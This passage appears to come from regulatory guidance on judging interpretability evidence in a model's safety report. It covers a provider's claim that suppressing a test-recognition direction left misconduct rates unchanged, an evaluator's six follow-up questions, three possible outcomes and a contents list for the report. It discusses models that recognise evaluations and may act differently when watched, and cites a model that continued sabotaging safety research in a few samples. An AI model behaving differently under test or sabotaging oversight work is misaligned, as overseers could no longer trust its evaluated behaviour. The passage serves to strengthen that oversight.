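> In version 4.1, suppressing a direction that separates the provider's test prompts from its ordinary prompts changed the misconduct rate on the test prompts from 0.4% to 0.5%. The 95% interval for the change is −0.3 to +0.5 percentage points, so the rate may have more than doubled. The provider has not shown that the direction represents test recognition on other prompts, or how completely suppression removes it. The claim does not cover version 4.2.

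She sends six questions with it:

1. **What can simple features of the prompts achieve?** In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one of the early probes had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. If length alone reaches 0.68 on the evaluator's prompts, a probe at 0.71 has found very little else.
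2. **In what share of recognised tests does suppression work?** The provider should estimate this with a positive control. Counting how often the model mentions a test won't do. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards but mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time.
3. **Which kind of test recognition did the provider suppress?** Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes wrote that the user was testing its abilities and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Suppressing both kinds at once could produce two opposite effects that cancel out.
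4. **Does the direction overlap with refusal?** Steering can change safety behaviour directly, without affecting test recognition, if the two directions overlap, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. If suppression happened to make the model more cautious, it could hide a rise in misconduct. The provider should remove the overlap and repeat the test.
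5. **What happened at the greatest strength?** The provider should send the transcripts from all six settings, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks in each of them.
6. **What are the results for version 4.2?** The provider should run the comparison with new random seeds and on the evaluator's prompts as well as its own.

### Three possible outcomes

The Code doesn't set out formal verdicts on individual findings, but the evaluator has three reasonable options once she has the answers:

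| Outcome | When it is justified | Consequence for the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as support | A new probe works on both sets of prompts, a positive control shows that suppression works often enough, and the results hold for version 4.2 | The finding supports using the test result as a guide to real use, within the stated interval |
| Accepted for a narrower scope | The figures are sound for version 4.1 on the provider's prompts, but the answers don't establish what the direction represents elsewhere | The provider may cite the revised claim, and test recognition remains an open doubt about real use |
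| Given no weight | The probe mainly follows layout, or suppression fails the positive control | The finding drops out of the safety argument, and the 0.4% stands without an answer to the objection that the model recognised the tests |

How often suppression has to work depends on the misconduct rate that the safety argument allows. If the limit is 2% in ordinary use, which is 1.6 percentage points above the test rate, suppression has to work in at least 0.5/1.6 ≈ 31% of recognised tests. If the limit is 1%, it has to work in about 83%. The same finding could therefore be enough for a model that drafts e-mails but not for one that can make payments.

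UK AISI's tests of Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card, resemble the middle outcome. The model continued sabotaging safety research in only 2 of 1,482 samples. UK AISI reported this result but added that all the models it tested could tell its evaluations from real use when asked. It could not be confident that the result reflected how the model behaves after release.

Giving a result no weight also has a precedent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluations were unreliable. Ignoring one interpretability finding is a smaller step than declining to issue a whole assessment, and it isn't a judgement that the model is unsafe.

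On the evidence so far, the evaluator should accept the revised claim for its narrower scope. The figures are reproducible, and the provider has stated the uncertainty honestly. But the claim adds little support to the safety argument, because it covers the provider's test prompts, while the risk arises in real use. If the provider can't supply a positive control, the evaluator should give the finding no weight on test recognition.

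### A contents list for the package

The list below applies to a Model Report that relies on at least one interpretability finding. "Required" means required of the Code's signatories. A provider that can provide only some of the recommended items should start with the manifest and the complete record of runs, because an assessor needs them to check the rest.

| Part | Required by the Code | Recommended in the literature |
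|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and argument | Detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins; conditions under which the reasons fail; how the provider decided to proceed (Measure 7.2) | A record for each finding; numbered assumptions (Lin and Liu); a structured argument with its defeaters (Barrett and colleagues) |
| 2. Model | How the provider developed the model; its versions and how they differ; its intended behaviour and system prompt (Measure 7.1) | A signed manifest with hashes of the weights, tokenizer and settings |
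| 3. Results | All relevant evaluation results, with methods and scoring; at least five random samples from each evaluation; any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk (Measure 7.3) | Every run, including failures and contrary results; raw activations where the provider can share them securely |
| 4. Quality of the evidence | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility; techniques that minimise deception by the model (Appendices 3.1 and 3.2) | Null baselines and interventions (Lan and colleagues); modal share and flip rate (Mahale); stability across resampled data for circuits (Méloux and colleagues); a positive control |
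| 5. Instruments | No separate entry, though evaluators must receive activations and gradients where appropriate (Appendix 3.4) | The probe or autoencoder, its training data, and the code that turns a result into a claim |
| 6. Outside checks | Available reports from external evaluators; reasons for choosing them, or for having none (Measure 7.4); the access and resources they received (Measure 7.3) | The depth of checking and level of assurance (Brundage and colleagues); unresolved disagreements with the auditor |
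| 7. Changes | Updates with a changelog, version number and date (Measure 7.6); documentation kept for at least ten years (Measure 10.1) | A graph of what each claim depends on (Lan and colleagues); earlier packages, with the models and tools needed to re-run them |
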